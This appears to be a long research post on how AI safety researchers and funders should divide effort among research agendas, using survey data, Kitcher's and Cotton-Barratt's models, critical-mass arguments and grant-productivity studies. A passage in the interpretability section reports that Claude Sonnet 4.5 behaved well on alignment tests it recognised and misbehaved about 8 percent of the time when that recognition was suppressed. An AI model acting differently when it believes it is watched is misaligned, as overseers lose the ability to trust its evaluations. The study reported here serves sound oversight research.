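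AI researchers outside the safety field have other priorities. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 4,260 people who had published AI papers, in June and July 2024, and asked what one thing worried them most. Only 3 percent named existential risk and 4 percent named alignment and control, compared with 10.6 percent for malicious use and 8.8 percent for misinformation. These answers are more than two years old, and only 7.6 percent of the people invited took part. A person can also worry most about a likely harm while believing that a much worse one is possible. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI at 5 percent. The summit attendees' median answer to a similar question was 25 percent.

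Language models give much more similar answers than people do. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) surveyed 241 models from 33 developers, and almost all of them gave loss of control as the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe from AI. Their answers are far from independent, because the models learned from much of the same text.

### Loss of control first, or a broader list

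The case for putting loss of control first depends on a high estimate of its probability. In a comment on the summit survey, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35 percent and called it the main reason to expect enormous loss of life in that time. If the dangers are separate, someone who shares this view has reason to work on takeover unless the work is very hard to advance or already crowded.

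One objection is that AI which reliably obeys its owners could help a small group to seize power, so success against one danger might increase another. If halving the largest danger in the example raised the second from 0.1 to 0.15, the chance of survival would still be 0.69, compared with 0.65 from halving both smaller dangers. The side effect weakens the case for working on loss of control, but the second danger would have to rise to almost 0.2 before the advantage disappeared.

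Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue for a broad portfolio of defences, of which alignment is only one part. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and if so, aligning the leading companies' models would not stop people from misusing other models. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected part of the portfolio and want it to become central. They also expect the pace of society's transformation to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on AI's abilities, which would leave more time to adapt.

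Resilience helps against several dangers, including some that nobody has thought of. It is least useful against a sudden, permanent loss of control, because society would have no chance to recover. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether a dangerous AI would cause smaller, recoverable disasters first. If it would, stronger institutions could limit the damage and give people time to correct the system. But if it could hide its aims until nobody could stop it, researchers would have to solve the problem beforehand.

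A funder who cannot settle this might average the estimates. If one adviser puts loss of control at 35 percent and another at 5 percent, the average is 20 percent, which could still make it the largest danger on the list. But some people are pessimistic about other dangers too, and in the survey by Clarke and colleagues the average probabilities for the five scenarios all fell between 15 and 18 percent. When the probabilities are that close, the choice depends mainly on which dangers the next researcher could do most to reduce.

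## How diminishing returns favour spreading

In 2022 a group of AI safety researchers argued that a field should not put everything behind the option with the highest expected value, because if that option fails, the field fails. They said investors avoid this mistake by holding many assets. Another safety researcher replied that investors instead diversify to reduce variance, a measure of how widely outcomes vary around their average, and accept a lower average return in exchange. A field trying to minimise the chance of catastrophe should not accept that exchange.

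The reply refutes the comparison with investors, but how a field should divide its people still depends on how returns change as people join an agenda, as the same researcher went on to say. If the first few people on a neglected agenda would add more than the last few on a crowded one, spreading raises expected value, so even someone with no aversion to risk should favour it.

### Why investors diversify

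Investment theory supports the reply. *Portfolio Selection* (Markowitz, 1952), the paper that founded modern portfolio theory, first considers an investor who cares only about expected return. A dollar in a given share has the same expected return however many other dollars the investor puts there. A portfolio's expected return is therefore a weighted average of the expected returns of its shares, which cannot be higher than the highest of them. If one share returns 10 percent a year on average and another 6 percent, an even mixture returns 8 percent, so this investor would put everything in the first.

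Markowitz thought it obvious that investors should diversify, and concluded that they must also dislike variance. Suppose the returns on two shares each have a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 20 percentage points. If the shares move independently, an even mixture has a standard deviation of about 14 points, and a cautious investor may give up two points of return for that reduction.

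The example with constant returns showed that a field gains nothing comparable. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome is the chance of success times the chance of failure, which is 0.25 with everyone on agenda A and 0.16 with everyone on B. A planner who wanted low variance would send everyone to B, even though the field would be more likely to fail there.

*Ozy vs. Scott on Charity Baskets* (Ozy and Scott, 2014) is a debate about much the same question for donations. Ozy thought donors as a group should spread their money as investors do. Scott Alexander replied that this confuses two ideas, "disaster aversion" and "low-hanging fruit".

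Alexander illustrated disaster aversion with a gamble that offers a 66 percent chance of ten times your salary and a 33 percent chance of no income. Most people would refuse, because poverty would hurt them more than riches would help. If a disease infected 100,000 people a year and doctors saved 10,000 of them, a gamble with the same odds of saving everyone or no one would save about 66,000 people on average. Alexander would accept that gamble, because the first life saved matters no more than the hundred-thousandth.

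Even someone who accepts the second gamble has a good reason to spread money, because some problems may be easy to solve. One disease might be so simple that a mediocre biologist could cure it, and the first dollar spent on it could then do more than the billionth dollar spent on a disease that had looked more promising.

### Moving people until marginal returns are equal

Tomasik (2013) points out that returns to funding diminish because an organisation usually hires its best people and starts its most important projects first. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce thought that as people learn more about a subject, each further improvement in their knowledge is worth less and takes more resources.

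Peirce also worked out how to divide effort when returns diminish. According to Mapping Ignorance's *The Grand Bazaar of Wisdom (2)* (2013), his 1879 note on the subject was one of the first uses of marginal utility theory in any field. In *Economy of Research*, a short section of *Lessons from the History of Science*, Peirce said that researchers should start with the most rewarding line of research and continue until more work there would be worth no more than the first work on another. They should then advance both, keeping them equally rewarding, until a third becomes worth starting, and so on.

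The rule works because a planner can always improve a division that breaks it. If someone on A adds less than they would add on B, moving them raises the field's total. The planner can keep moving people until the next researcher would add the same amount to either agenda, or until everyone is on one agenda and the last person there still adds more than the first person on the other would. This assumes that returns diminish from the start. If an agenda achieves little below a critical mass, the division with equal marginal returns can be the worst one instead of the best.

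A field can follow the rule without a central planner. Alexander expected donors to roughly follow it if each looked up the charities' current budgets and gave to whichever had the highest marginal return. As one charity received more money, its marginal return would fall and later donors would turn to another. If several large funders decide at once, however, they may all fill the same funding gap. Alexander suggested that each donor then divide its money in the proportions it would like everyone to use.

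A large donor that spreads its money avoids crowding any single project, but it also knows less about each one. Tomasik guessed that $1 billion would be only 300 to 500 times as valuable as $1 million, because nobody can examine hundreds of small charities as carefully as one or two. Coefficient Giving's shortage of grantmakers limits it in a similar way.

### Kitcher's model

Kitcher's argument for dividing scientists among methods applies the same rule to a particular curve. In the simplest version of Kitcher's model, an agenda's chance of success with n researchers is

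p(1 − e^(−kn)),

where p is the agenda's ceiling, e is about 2.718, and k measures how quickly the agenda responds to effort. Each new researcher closes the same fraction of the remaining gap between the present chance and the ceiling. When k is 0.05, that fraction is about 5 percent. On agenda A, with its ceiling of 0.5, the first researcher adds 0.024 to the chance of success, the twentieth adds 0.0094 and the hundredth adds less than 0.0002.

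The first researcher on B adds 0.0098. Following Peirce's procedure, the planner therefore assigns the first 19 researchers to A and the twentieth to B. The planner then alternates between the two agendas, ending with 59 researchers on A and 41 on B.

A formula gives the same answer directly. The marginal return is the slope of the curve, pke^(−kn). With N researchers in total, n of them on A, the slopes are equal when

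p₁e^(−kn) = p₂e^(−k(N − n)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the ceilings of A and B. Taking natural logarithms (ln) of both sides and solving for n gives

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) ÷ 2k.

With k = 0.05, this is (5 + 0.916) ÷ 0.1, or about 59. With k = 0.005, it is about 142, which is more than the 100 people in the field, so all of them should work on A. The table gives the field's chance of success in both cases.

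| Researchers on A | Researchers on B | k = 0.05 | k = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.497 | 0.197 |
| 75 | 25 | 0.631 | 0.180 |
| 59 | 41 | 0.648 | 0.165 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.643 | 0.155 |
| 0 | 100 | 0.199 | 0.079 |

Spreading raises the chance of success from 0.50 to 0.65 when the agendas respond quickly, but lowers it when they respond slowly, as it did with constant returns.

B's ceiling is 40 percent as high as A's, so the first person on B adds more than the last person on A once less than 40 percent of A's potential remains. The planner should therefore spread the workforce if putting all 100 people on A would take it more than 60 percent of the way to its ceiling. With k = 0.05 they would take it 99 percent of the way, so some should work on B. With k = 0.005 they would take it only 39 percent of the way, so all of them should work on A. A larger workforce, a higher k or a smaller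 gap between the ceilings would each make spreading more attractive. Even with k = 0.005, a field of more than about 183 people should put some of them on B.

The researcher who rejected the comparison with investors was unsure whether AI safety had reached diminishing returns, because the field was small compared with machine learning. By McAleese's estimates, the number of technical safety researchers doubled between 2022 and 2025. This growth strengthens the case for spreading effort, unless the number of agendas worth staffing grew just as fast.

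Nobody knows k for any real agenda. A planner who thinks 0.05 and 0.005 equally likely should still spread, because the 59–41 division gives an average chance of success of 0.41, compared with 0.35 for putting everyone on A. If the agendas respond quickly, concentrating leaves dozens of people adding almost nothing, whereas if they respond slowly, spreading lowers the chance of success by only about three percentage points.

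The model also assumes that A and B cannot both work. Kitcher made this assumption to simplify the algebra and said the conclusions are similar without it. If the two agendas succeed or fail independently, the best division with k = 0.05 shifts to about 64 and 36, and the chance of success is 0.57, compared with 0.50 from A alone.

### Work that is useful only in combination

The group that compared the field to an investor also had a better argument. A safe outcome depends on several factors that multiply, including whether a technical solution exists and whether AI developers adopt it. Suppose the chance of a solution is 0.8 and the chance that developers would use it is 0.1. The chance of both is then 0.08. Raising the first factor by 0.1 increases that to 0.09, while raising the second by 0.1 doubles it to 0.16. As one factor improves, work on the other becomes more valuable. Peirce made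 a similar point about kinds of information that are useful only together.

This supports spreading effort across the parts of a solution, even for someone confident about which technical agenda is best. But the group went too far in comparing neglect of a factor to setting it to zero, because governments, companies and people outside the field may improve a factor that safety researchers ignore. The choice still depends on how much the next researcher would add to each factor.

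### When nobody knows how hard the problem is

Owen Cotton-Barratt's model is meant for people who do not know how difficult a problem is, even to within a factor of ten. In the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, a problem stays unsolved until people have spent a certain amount of effort on it, and then it is completely solved. Because nobody knows where that threshold lies, Cotton-Barratt assumes that it is equally likely to fall within each doubling of effort, over some plausible range from x to y. The chance of success by the time total effort reaches z is then

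log(z/x) ÷ log(y/x).

Suppose a problem could take anywhere from x to y researcher-years to solve, and each doubling in that range is equally likely to contain the amount required. The chance of solving it within z researcher-years is then the number of doublings from x to z, divided by the number from x to y. For example, a range of 10 to 100,000 researcher-years contains four tenfold increases, each worth 25 percentage points. The chance of success is 25 percent after 100 researcher-years, and raising it to 50 percent takes another 900.

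Returns of this kind are called logarithmic. The marginal return is proportional to 1/z, so it halves whenever total effort doubles. Cotton-Barratt found the same pattern in a related model with no upper limit on difficulty.

If agendas A and B have the same range of possible difficulty, we can apply this to them by multiplying each curve by the agenda's ceiling. With n people on A, the marginal returns are proportional to 0.5/n on A and 0.2/(100 − n) on B. They are equal when A has 2.5 times as many people as B, or about 71 on A and 29 on B. With equal ranges, each agenda's share of people is proportional to its prospects.

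If the range runs from 1 to 10,000 researchers, this division gives a 0.30 chance of success, compared with 0.25 if everyone works on A. An even split comes within one percentage point of the best result, so the planner can gain from spreading without precise estimates of the prospects.

The best division also depends on the width of each range. If the uncertainty about A spans four tenfold increases in effort and the uncertainty about B spans only two, each doubling of effort covers twice as large a share of B's range as of A's. The best division is then about 56 for A and 44 for B, although A's prospects are still 2.5 times as good.

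The two models imply different splits for a large field. In Kitcher's model, with k = 0.05, A should always have about 18 more people than B, so a field of 1,000 should split almost evenly. By then both agendas are so close to their ceilings that differences in prospects hardly matter. Under logarithmic returns, A would still get 714 of the 1,000. Returns that diminish more slowly favour A even more. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher proposed that the number of important findings grows with the square root of the number of all findings. If an agenda's chance of success grew with the square root of the number of people on it, 86 of the original 100 should work on A.

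### Counting everyone who already works on an agenda

These calculations concern the total effort on an agenda, including work the planner does not control. Suppose 200 university researchers already work on A and none on B. Under logarithmic returns, the best split of all 300 people is 214 on A and 86 on B, so the planner should send 14 of the field's own 100 researchers to A and 86 to B. A funder can therefore consider A the better agenda and still spend most of its money on B.

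The same reasoning gives a rough check on how AI safety divides its people. McAleese counts 122 people in interpretability and 8 in agent foundations. If the two fields have equally wide ranges of difficulty and returns are logarithmic, that split is justified only if interpretability is about 15 times as likely to succeed, or if its success would be worth about 15 times as much. Someone who thinks interpretability is only twice as promising should want the next researcher to go to agent foundations, provided that person would be good at it. Correcting the count would reverse this conclusion only if it changed the ratio greatly.

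But a research field contains many problems, so a single threshold describes it poorly. Cotton-Barratt argues in *Areas of endeavour* that returns should still be roughly logarithmic if the problems vary widely in difficulty and the harder ones are not systematically more valuable. Suppose there are about as many problems that take 10 to 100 units of effort as problems that take 100 to 1,000. Solving the second group yields roughly the same benefit as solving the first but takes ten times as much effort.

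Returns can diminish in this way even if researchers do not know which problems are easiest. In one of Cotton-Barratt's simulations, they work on 100 equally valuable problems at the same time, each 5 percent harder than the one before. The marginal return after 1,000 units of effort is about a quarter of what it was after 200, compared with a fifth if returns were exactly logarithmic.

The approximation is less accurate near the beginning or end of a field. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units in the same simulation, the marginal return falls by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2, because few problems remain and researchers concentrate on them. AI safety is young, so inaccuracy near the beginning matters more. Cotton-Barratt compared the theory with real-world data in *The law of logarithmic returns* (2015), but the main reason to apply it to AI safety is that we don't know how hard the problems are.

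### Where the logarithmic model fails

A planner who knows something about a problem's structure should use that knowledge. One commenter on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, a 2022 post that relies on logarithmic returns, gave the example of COVID-19 vaccines. When the disease emerged, increasing spending from $1 million to $2 million would not have noticeably raised the chance of vaccinating billions of people, while increasing it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have. Logarithmic returns would imply equal gains from both doublings, but everyone knew that distribution would be hugely expensive.

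An AI safety agenda may have a similar minimum requirement, such as the compute needed to experiment on large models. If neither A nor B could succeed with fewer than 30 people, the 29 people on B would achieve nothing. A problem can also have a known but slow solution. The chance of success then jumps when effort reaches the amount that solution requires, and the planner can aim for that amount.

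Some problems are so neglected that new donors or researchers may have nowhere to start. Another reader of the 2022 post had studied adaptation to extreme heat and could find no organisation to fund. The post acknowledges that some problems have no plan of attack, so more people would not know where to begin. A commenter applied this to AI, citing a report that MIRI saw no promising approach to the core of the problem. If an agenda has no promising approach, the next person to join might not achieve much, even if few people work on it.

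Some problems may also have no solution. The basic model assumes that enough effort guarantees success, and Cotton-Barratt's remedy is to multiply the model's answer by the probability that the problem is solvable. Kitcher's ceilings already include that probability.

Failure lowers the probability that a problem is solvable, but it also raises the chance that the next tenfold increase in effort will solve the problem if a solution exists. In the example with a range of 10 to 100,000 researcher-years, suppose there is an even chance that no solution exists. After 1,000 researcher-years without success, the probability that the problem is solvable has fallen from one half to one third. If it is solvable, the next tenfold increase in effort covers half of the remaining range on a logarithmic scale, so that increase offers about a 17 percent chance of success, compared with 50 percent if people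 knew that a solution existed. A field that keeps dividing its people the same way after years of failure on one agenda is therefore probably using an outdated estimate of that agenda's prospects.

### The early focus on reinforcement learning

The group that argued for diversification in 2022 wrote that, until shortly before then, safety researchers had spent a very large share of their effort on reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and error from rewards. Some early researchers had thought it the most promising route to AGI. Few people worked on safety in the rest of deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks), which went on to produce large language models. The group thought the field's leaders could easily have avoided this by diversifying.

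They gave no figures for how many people worked on each subject. The subjects also overlap, since modern reinforcement learning usually trains deep networks, and some of the research would have been useful for both. There were good arguments for the bet at the time. After AlphaGo's success, many people hoped that AI systems could learn from cheap simulations instead of expensive human-labelled examples. OpenAI began with an almost complete focus on reinforcement learning. The example looks even weaker now that companies use reinforcement learning to train language models to reason and act as agents.

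The group's case is more convincing where it relies on what people could have known earlier. They thought the safety problems in reinforcement learning were much less tractable than those in supervised learning, where a network learns from labelled examples. Most machine learning researchers were already working on deep learning outside reinforcement learning. If both points are right, the first few safety researchers to move there would probably have found easier problems than the next person to join the many already working on safety in reinforcement learning.

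Even a planner who strongly favoured reinforcement learning should then have moved some people to an alternative. If reinforcement learning had seemed four times as promising, and the two had equal ranges of difficulty, a planner who assumed logarithmic returns would have put a fifth of the field on the alternative. That would have been a useful correction, but smaller than the heavy diversification the group recommended.

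## Critical mass and the risk of spreading too thin

Moving a fifth of the field to an alternative helps only if those people can get something done there. The first person on an agenda may have no collaborators, no tools and nobody to check the results, and so may be less productive than people who join later, which is the opposite of diminishing returns. An agenda may therefore need a critical mass, an amount of effort below which it achieves little and above which added effort achieves much more. A field that divides its people among many agendas could leave all of them below critical mass.

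An agenda can need several kinds of expert. Timaeus is a research organisation that applies a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory to alignment. Few people could do all four of the jobs it advertised, which were for theorists to prove theorems, statisticians to improve its sampling methods, experimentalists to try those methods on large models, and engineers to build the software (Timaeus, 2026).

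Researchers also need colleagues who find their mistakes. In a 2025 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Neel Nanda of DeepMind described a well-known experiment in which researchers altered a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked how to reach the tower, the model then gave directions to Rome, as if the researchers had replaced one stored fact with another. Later work suggested that they had only added a signal strong enough to override the old fact. If someone mentioned the tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model answered Rome. One of Nanda's own papers needed two follow-ups to correct its errors, and those follow-ups might not have been written if only two people had been working on the agenda.

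### Kitcher's S-shaped curve

Kitcher doubted that the first people on a method are always the most productive, and offered a second return function for cases in which they are not. With n people on an agenda, in a field of N people, the chance of success is

p(3n² − 2n³/kN) ÷ k²N²

until n reaches kN, and p after that. The agenda is saturated at kN people, so anyone who joins later adds nothing. A low k now means that an agenda needs few people, whereas in the exponential curve it meant that the agenda responded slowly.

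If x = n ÷ kN is the fraction of its full staff that an agenda has, the formula for its chance of success becomes p(3x² − 2x³). An agenda with a tenth of its full staff has about 3 percent of its maximum chance of success, p. With half it has 50 percent, and with nine-tenths it has 97 percent. A new person adds most when the agenda is half staffed, because the curve is steepest there.

The table applies this to the 100 researchers and two agendas, with ceilings of 0.5 for A and 0.2 for B.

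| People needed to saturate each agenda | All 100 on A | 50 on each | Best division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 (at least 30 on each) |
| 80 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.54 (72 on A, 28 on B) |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.50 (all on A) |
| 200 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.25 (all on A) |

If 30 people are enough for each agenda, the planner can fully staff both and doesn't have to choose. If each needs 80, the planner can fully staff A and put the remaining 20 people on B, which gives a 0.53 chance. Moving eight people from A to B raises that chance slightly, because the last few people on A add almost nothing, while B now has enough people that each additional one helps more.

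If each agenda needs 100 people, moving people from A to B gives up a fraction of A's potential and gains the same fraction of B's smaller potential, so the planner does best by putting everyone on A. If each agenda needs 200 people, the field is too small to complete even one, and splitting it evenly cuts the chance of success by more than half.

Peirce's rule of equal marginal returns fails badly in this last case. Marginal returns are equal with 21 people on A and 79 on B, but that division gives a chance of only 0.08, the lowest of any. Moving people in either direction would improve it, so a planner who started there and considered moving only one person at a time could end up with everyone on B, at 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.10, and miss the much better option of putting everyone on A.

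A planner rarely knows the saturation point. One who thought the four values in the table equally likely would get an average chance of 0.46 from a 70–30 split, 0.44 from putting everyone on A and 0.41 from an even split. The 70–30 split does best only because 30 people might be enough. If the planner rules that out, putting everyone on A gives 0.42 and the 70–30 split gives 0.38. So the objection to spreading depends on how large the critical mass is compared with the field.

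### Why one person cannot start an agenda

Even when a field has enough people for two agendas, nobody may want to start the second. Kitcher imagined scientists who each want a prize for solving the problem, and assumed that if a method works, everyone using it is equally likely to win. Suppose 30 people are enough to saturate an agenda, and all 100 researchers work on A. Each has a 0.5 ÷ 100 = 0.005 chance of the prize. Someone who left to work alone on B would have a chance of about 0.0007.

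Someone who cared only about the field's success would still leave A, because it has 70 more people than it can use. But that person would achieve very little unless others followed, and might reasonably doubt that they would.

Kitcher's remedy is for several people to "jump ship together". If a laboratory director changes methods and the graduate students follow, the whole group moves at once. If ten people moved to B together, each would have a slightly better chance of the prize than before. Once twelve were there, others would gain by joining them, and the field would settle at about 72 people on A and 28 on B, with almost the full 0.70 chance of success. However, this gives the director a lot of power, and a mistake by the director would move the whole group in the wrong direction.

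A funder can do the same by paying for a whole team, and can also see more of the field than most researchers do. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, simulated 500 scientists choosing between two projects with equal payoffs, one of which was harder and needed more people. Each scientist picked the project they thought they would add most to. When they could all see one another's choices, they divided the labour sensibly, as earlier models had predicted. When they could see fewer colleagues, more of them chose the easier project, because it seemed to still need help. When they could see only close neighbours, nobody worked on the harder one. This also happens when returns diminish from the start, so a field can neglect an agenda for lack of information even if one person could usefully begin it.

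### If only finished work helps

The safety researcher who rejected the comparison with investors raised the more extreme possibility that alignment work reduces the risk only once it is fully mature. If so, the field should perhaps put all its effort into making the most likely route to AGI safe, since half-solving two problems would not reduce the risk.

We can represent this by replacing Kitcher's curve with a step, so that an agenda has no chance of success until it is fully staffed and then reaches its ceiling at once. If each agenda needs 80 people, the 72–28 division's chance of success falls from 0.54 to zero, while putting everyone on A still gives 0.50. But if each needs 30, the field can fully staff both, and if each needs 200, it can fully staff neither. The argument supports putting everyone on one agenda only when each agenda needs more than half of the field but no more than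 all of it.

It also requires that unfinished work be nearly useless, and interpretability provides some evidence against that. Researchers once hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) called that goal far out of reach but described a case in which partial understanding was enough. The rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had fallen to zero with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. Anthropic's researchers found a pattern in its internal activity associated with this recognition. When they subtracted the pattern, the model misbehaved about 8 percent of the time. They had found it with a single pair of contrasting prompts and understood little else about the model's internal workings.

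Finding a fault is easier than proving there are none. Nanda told Wiblin that neither interpretability nor any other method would ever reliably rule out deception, and therefore wants several imperfect safeguards in layers. If those layers can keep an advanced system safe, immature work on each is valuable. But someone who thinks such a system would find any remaining gap has reason to keep accepting the maturity argument, and the case of Claude Sonnet 4.5 should not change their mind.

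*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that DeepMind's new approach makes it harder for interpretability to mature. If teams compare each interpretability method with easier ways of changing a model's behaviour, they will keep the methods that do well on the chosen measure, even if others would have taught them more about the model. DeepMind's team had already addressed this kind of worry by calling complete reverse-engineering "one bet among several" that might still work with more time and money. They thought an additional researcher would usually do more good on practical problems. That is a claim about marginal returns, so it leaves room for a group to pursue the older goal.

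### Agendas that grew and agendas that closed

Timaeus began in October 2023 with a core team of three and a grant of $142,000. According to Timaeus, its agenda came from Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, and the team already worked with nine other people, some at universities. It could also draw on a mathematical theory that Sumio Watanabe had founded. By spring 2026 it had about 20 people, offices in three cities, and money from Coefficient Giving and AISI.

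Three people were enough to start an organisation, but more than three people were working on the agenda from the beginning. The growth is weak evidence of progress on alignment, because funders had to judge the work long before anyone could know whether it would make advanced AI safer.

Interpretability grew much more, from a handful of safety researchers around 2020 to hundreds by 2025. Nanda gave Wiblin several reasons, including good tutorials, experiments that need little compute, and the appeal of understanding an alien mind. Researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, were already examining the insides of language models, so the newcomers did not have to build everything themselves. Nanda now thinks interpretability is probably too popular compared with other alignment research. An agenda that has passed critical mass can thus keep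 growing because it has become easy to join, long after new researchers would do more good elsewhere.

Other agendas are active with far fewer people. The *Shallow review* estimates that more than 500 full-time equivalents work on adjusting models' behaviour by further training, but only 10 to 50 on unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) gives 30 to 60 for the practical approach that DeepMind favours. The *Shallow review* lists 18 recent outputs on unlearning, so a few dozen people are enough to produce a steady stream of papers, though they may not be enough to solve the problem. Nanda argues that unlearning mostly suppresses knowledge, and that anyone with full control of a model can fairly easily bring it back.

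The best-documented closures of research agendas had causes other than an inability to find enough people, which suggests that small size is not the usual cause of failure.

MIRI, Krakovna's example of a group with unusual assumptions, started a new research programme in 2017. By December 2020 Nate Soares, one of MIRI's leaders, had concluded that the programme had "largely failed". MIRI said that neither Soares nor its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. MIRI then scaled back its alignment research, and in 2023 it began to turn towards public communication and policy (MIRI, 2024).

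MIRI's Agent Foundations team left at the end of June 2024 to work independently. MIRI's leaders had considered sponsoring it as an independent group, but decided to part ways. Abram Demski (2024), a member of the team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that the decision process, and later grant applications and job hunting, had used up much of the research time in the first half of the year. The team's members lost some of what an organisation provides, such as salaries and administration, though the team did not close for lack of people.

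Large efforts can end too. OpenAI pledged compute for aligning superintelligence, but the *Shallow review* found that the company's Superalignment team had no named successor by late 2025. DeepMind's interpretability researchers spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, tools for breaking a network's activity into separate concepts. For one family of models, this took 20 petabytes of storage and about as much compute as went into GPT-3. The researchers later concluded that they had measured progress badly, and that simpler methods were often better at finding a concept they already knew to look for. They moved most of their effort elsewhere, though they still consider the tools useful for discovering unexpected things.

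The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) had planned to fund a large, dedicated machine learning team through its Safeguarded AI programme. It cancelled the competition shortly before applications were due because it expected commercial AI models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway, which made such a team look unnecessary (ARIA, 2025). ARIA moved the £18 million to software tools, as described in its *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*.

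These cases suggest that a team can start with a handful of people if the wider field supplies colleagues, training and tools, and that a few dozen people can keep an agenda active. We cannot estimate kN from them, because nobody knows how much of its potential any of these agendas has realised. They also leave out researchers who never started an agenda because they could not find a single collaborator. If that is common, the record of known agendas understates the importance of critical mass.

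AI is also changing the threshold. Timaeus says AI assistants now do so much of its calculation, coding and experimental work that the main limit is checking and supervising them. An agenda may therefore need fewer people than it did in 2023, but a larger proportion of them must be experienced.

### What it costs to reach critical mass

The simplest reply to the objection is to fund fewer agendas and staff each one properly. Suppose exactly one of ten agendas can work, the planner thinks them equally promising, and each needs 50 people. With ten people on every agenda, the field has about a 10 percent chance of success on Kitcher's curve. With 50 people on each of two agendas, it has a 20 percent chance, but there is an 80 percent chance that nobody is working on the right one. Coefficient Giving has moved towards funding teams more generously. It says that not every organisation or idea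 should grow, but that it wants to fund the teams it believes in generously. Most of the grants of more than $20 million it has made for global catastrophic risks date from 2026.

A funder can lower the threshold by choosing related agendas that share tools, managers and reviewers, as Resolution plans to do with its research areas. But related agendas are more likely to fail together.

The field could also take the agendas in turn. If each needs 100 people, everyone could work on A for five years and then, if A fails, move to B. The chance of success would be 0.50 after the first five years and 0.70 after ten. If only the total amount of work matters, an even split might also reach 0.70 after ten years, but it would be at only 0.35 after five. If an agenda needs 100 people working at the same time, the even split would never get past 0.35.

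Taking turns is a poor plan if AI becomes dangerous before B's turn comes. It also assumes that people can change subjects easily. Kitcher warned that retraining is difficult, and Demski's case shows that people can lose months by changing employers even when they keep the same subject. DeepMind's team found that many of its skills carried over when it changed direction, but it was moving between similar problems. Mathematicians who work on agent foundations might take much longer to become useful in experiments on large models.

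A larger field could complete more agendas at once. If each needs 80 people, a field of 160 could finish both A and B and raise its chance of success from 0.54 to 0.70. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety puts the field's growth at around 20 percent a year. At that rate, a field of 100 people would reach 160 in about two and a half years. If each agenda needs 200 people, the field would have to reach 400 to complete both, which would take more than seven years. Training newcomers also takes senior researchers away from their own work, so growth may slow an agenda down before speeding it up.

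Safety researchers can avoid some of that delay by involving people from mainstream machine learning and mathematics. Timaeus is starting a fellowship for tenured academics who want to contribute without leaving their posts. These academics already have students, equipment and, in many cases, their own funding. But they also choose their own problems, and a project that begins as safety research can drift towards whatever is easiest to publish.

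Timaeus acknowledged in 2023 that its research and outreach might both speed up the development of more capable AI. It argued that scientists were becoming interested in alignment anyway, so the open questions were when they would start contributing and what they would work on. This is a good reason to offer those scientists useful problems, but a weaker reason to recruit people who would otherwise have stayed away. Borrowing scientists from other fields is safest for agendas whose results would do little to make AI more capable. Such an agenda may need only a few safety researchers of its own, to pose the problems and check that the answers are still relevant to the risks from AI.

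## What the record of research funding shows

Nobody has measured how the returns to an AI safety agenda change as more effort goes into it, but other sciences have long records of what funders paid and what researchers published. Several groups have used these records to study whether bigger grants, departments and teams achieve more per dollar or per person.

### Larger grants

Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, studied 374 Canadian university researchers who held grants from the country's main funder of natural science. They compared each person's funding over four years with four measures of scientific impact, and assumed that the two are related by a power function,

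I = aF^b,

where I is impact, F is funding, and a and b are constants estimated from the data. If b is 1, doubling a grant doubles its impact. If b is below 1, two small grants achieve more than one grant of twice the size, and if b is above 1, they achieve less. The table gives their estimates of b.

| Measure of impact | Animal biology | Chemistry | Ecology and evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.39 |
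| Citations to those papers | 0.76 | 1.14 | 0.73 |
| Citations to the best-cited paper | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Number of highly cited papers | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.43 |

When b is 0.40, doubling the funding produces only 32 percent more papers. But in five of the twelve cases, including all three for total citations, b was not significantly different from 1, so constant returns would also fit the data in those cases.

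Funding explained at most 28 percent of the variation between researchers, so if a funder backs two people, there is a good chance that one will do much better than the other. On average, the most cited paper by one well-funded researcher had 14 percent fewer citations than the most cited paper by either of two researchers who each had half as much money.

Able researchers tend to win larger grants, which should make large grants look more productive than they are. Differences in cost have the opposite effect, because researchers who need expensive equipment must spend more to produce the same paper. Fortin and Currie avoided some of these problems by comparing researchers with their own earlier records. Those whose grants grew did not predictably publish more.

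Most other studies also find that returns diminish. *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2019) reviewed 92 papers, 19 of which compared grant size with scientific performance. In 17 of the 19, larger grants had worse results, made no difference, or brought stagnant or diminishing returns above some size. The other two found that larger grants did better, but did not check whether the gains diminished as grants grew.

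Returns diminish at widely different funding levels. At one American institute, extra funding brought only modest gains once a laboratory had about $250,000 to $300,000, and output fell above $750,000. At another, returns on basic research projects diminished only above about $4.5 million. Aagaard and colleagues concluded that grants can be too small as well as too large. They also warned that most of the evidence comes from North America and biomedicine, and that ten of the 24 studies relating funding to performance looked only at simple correlations.

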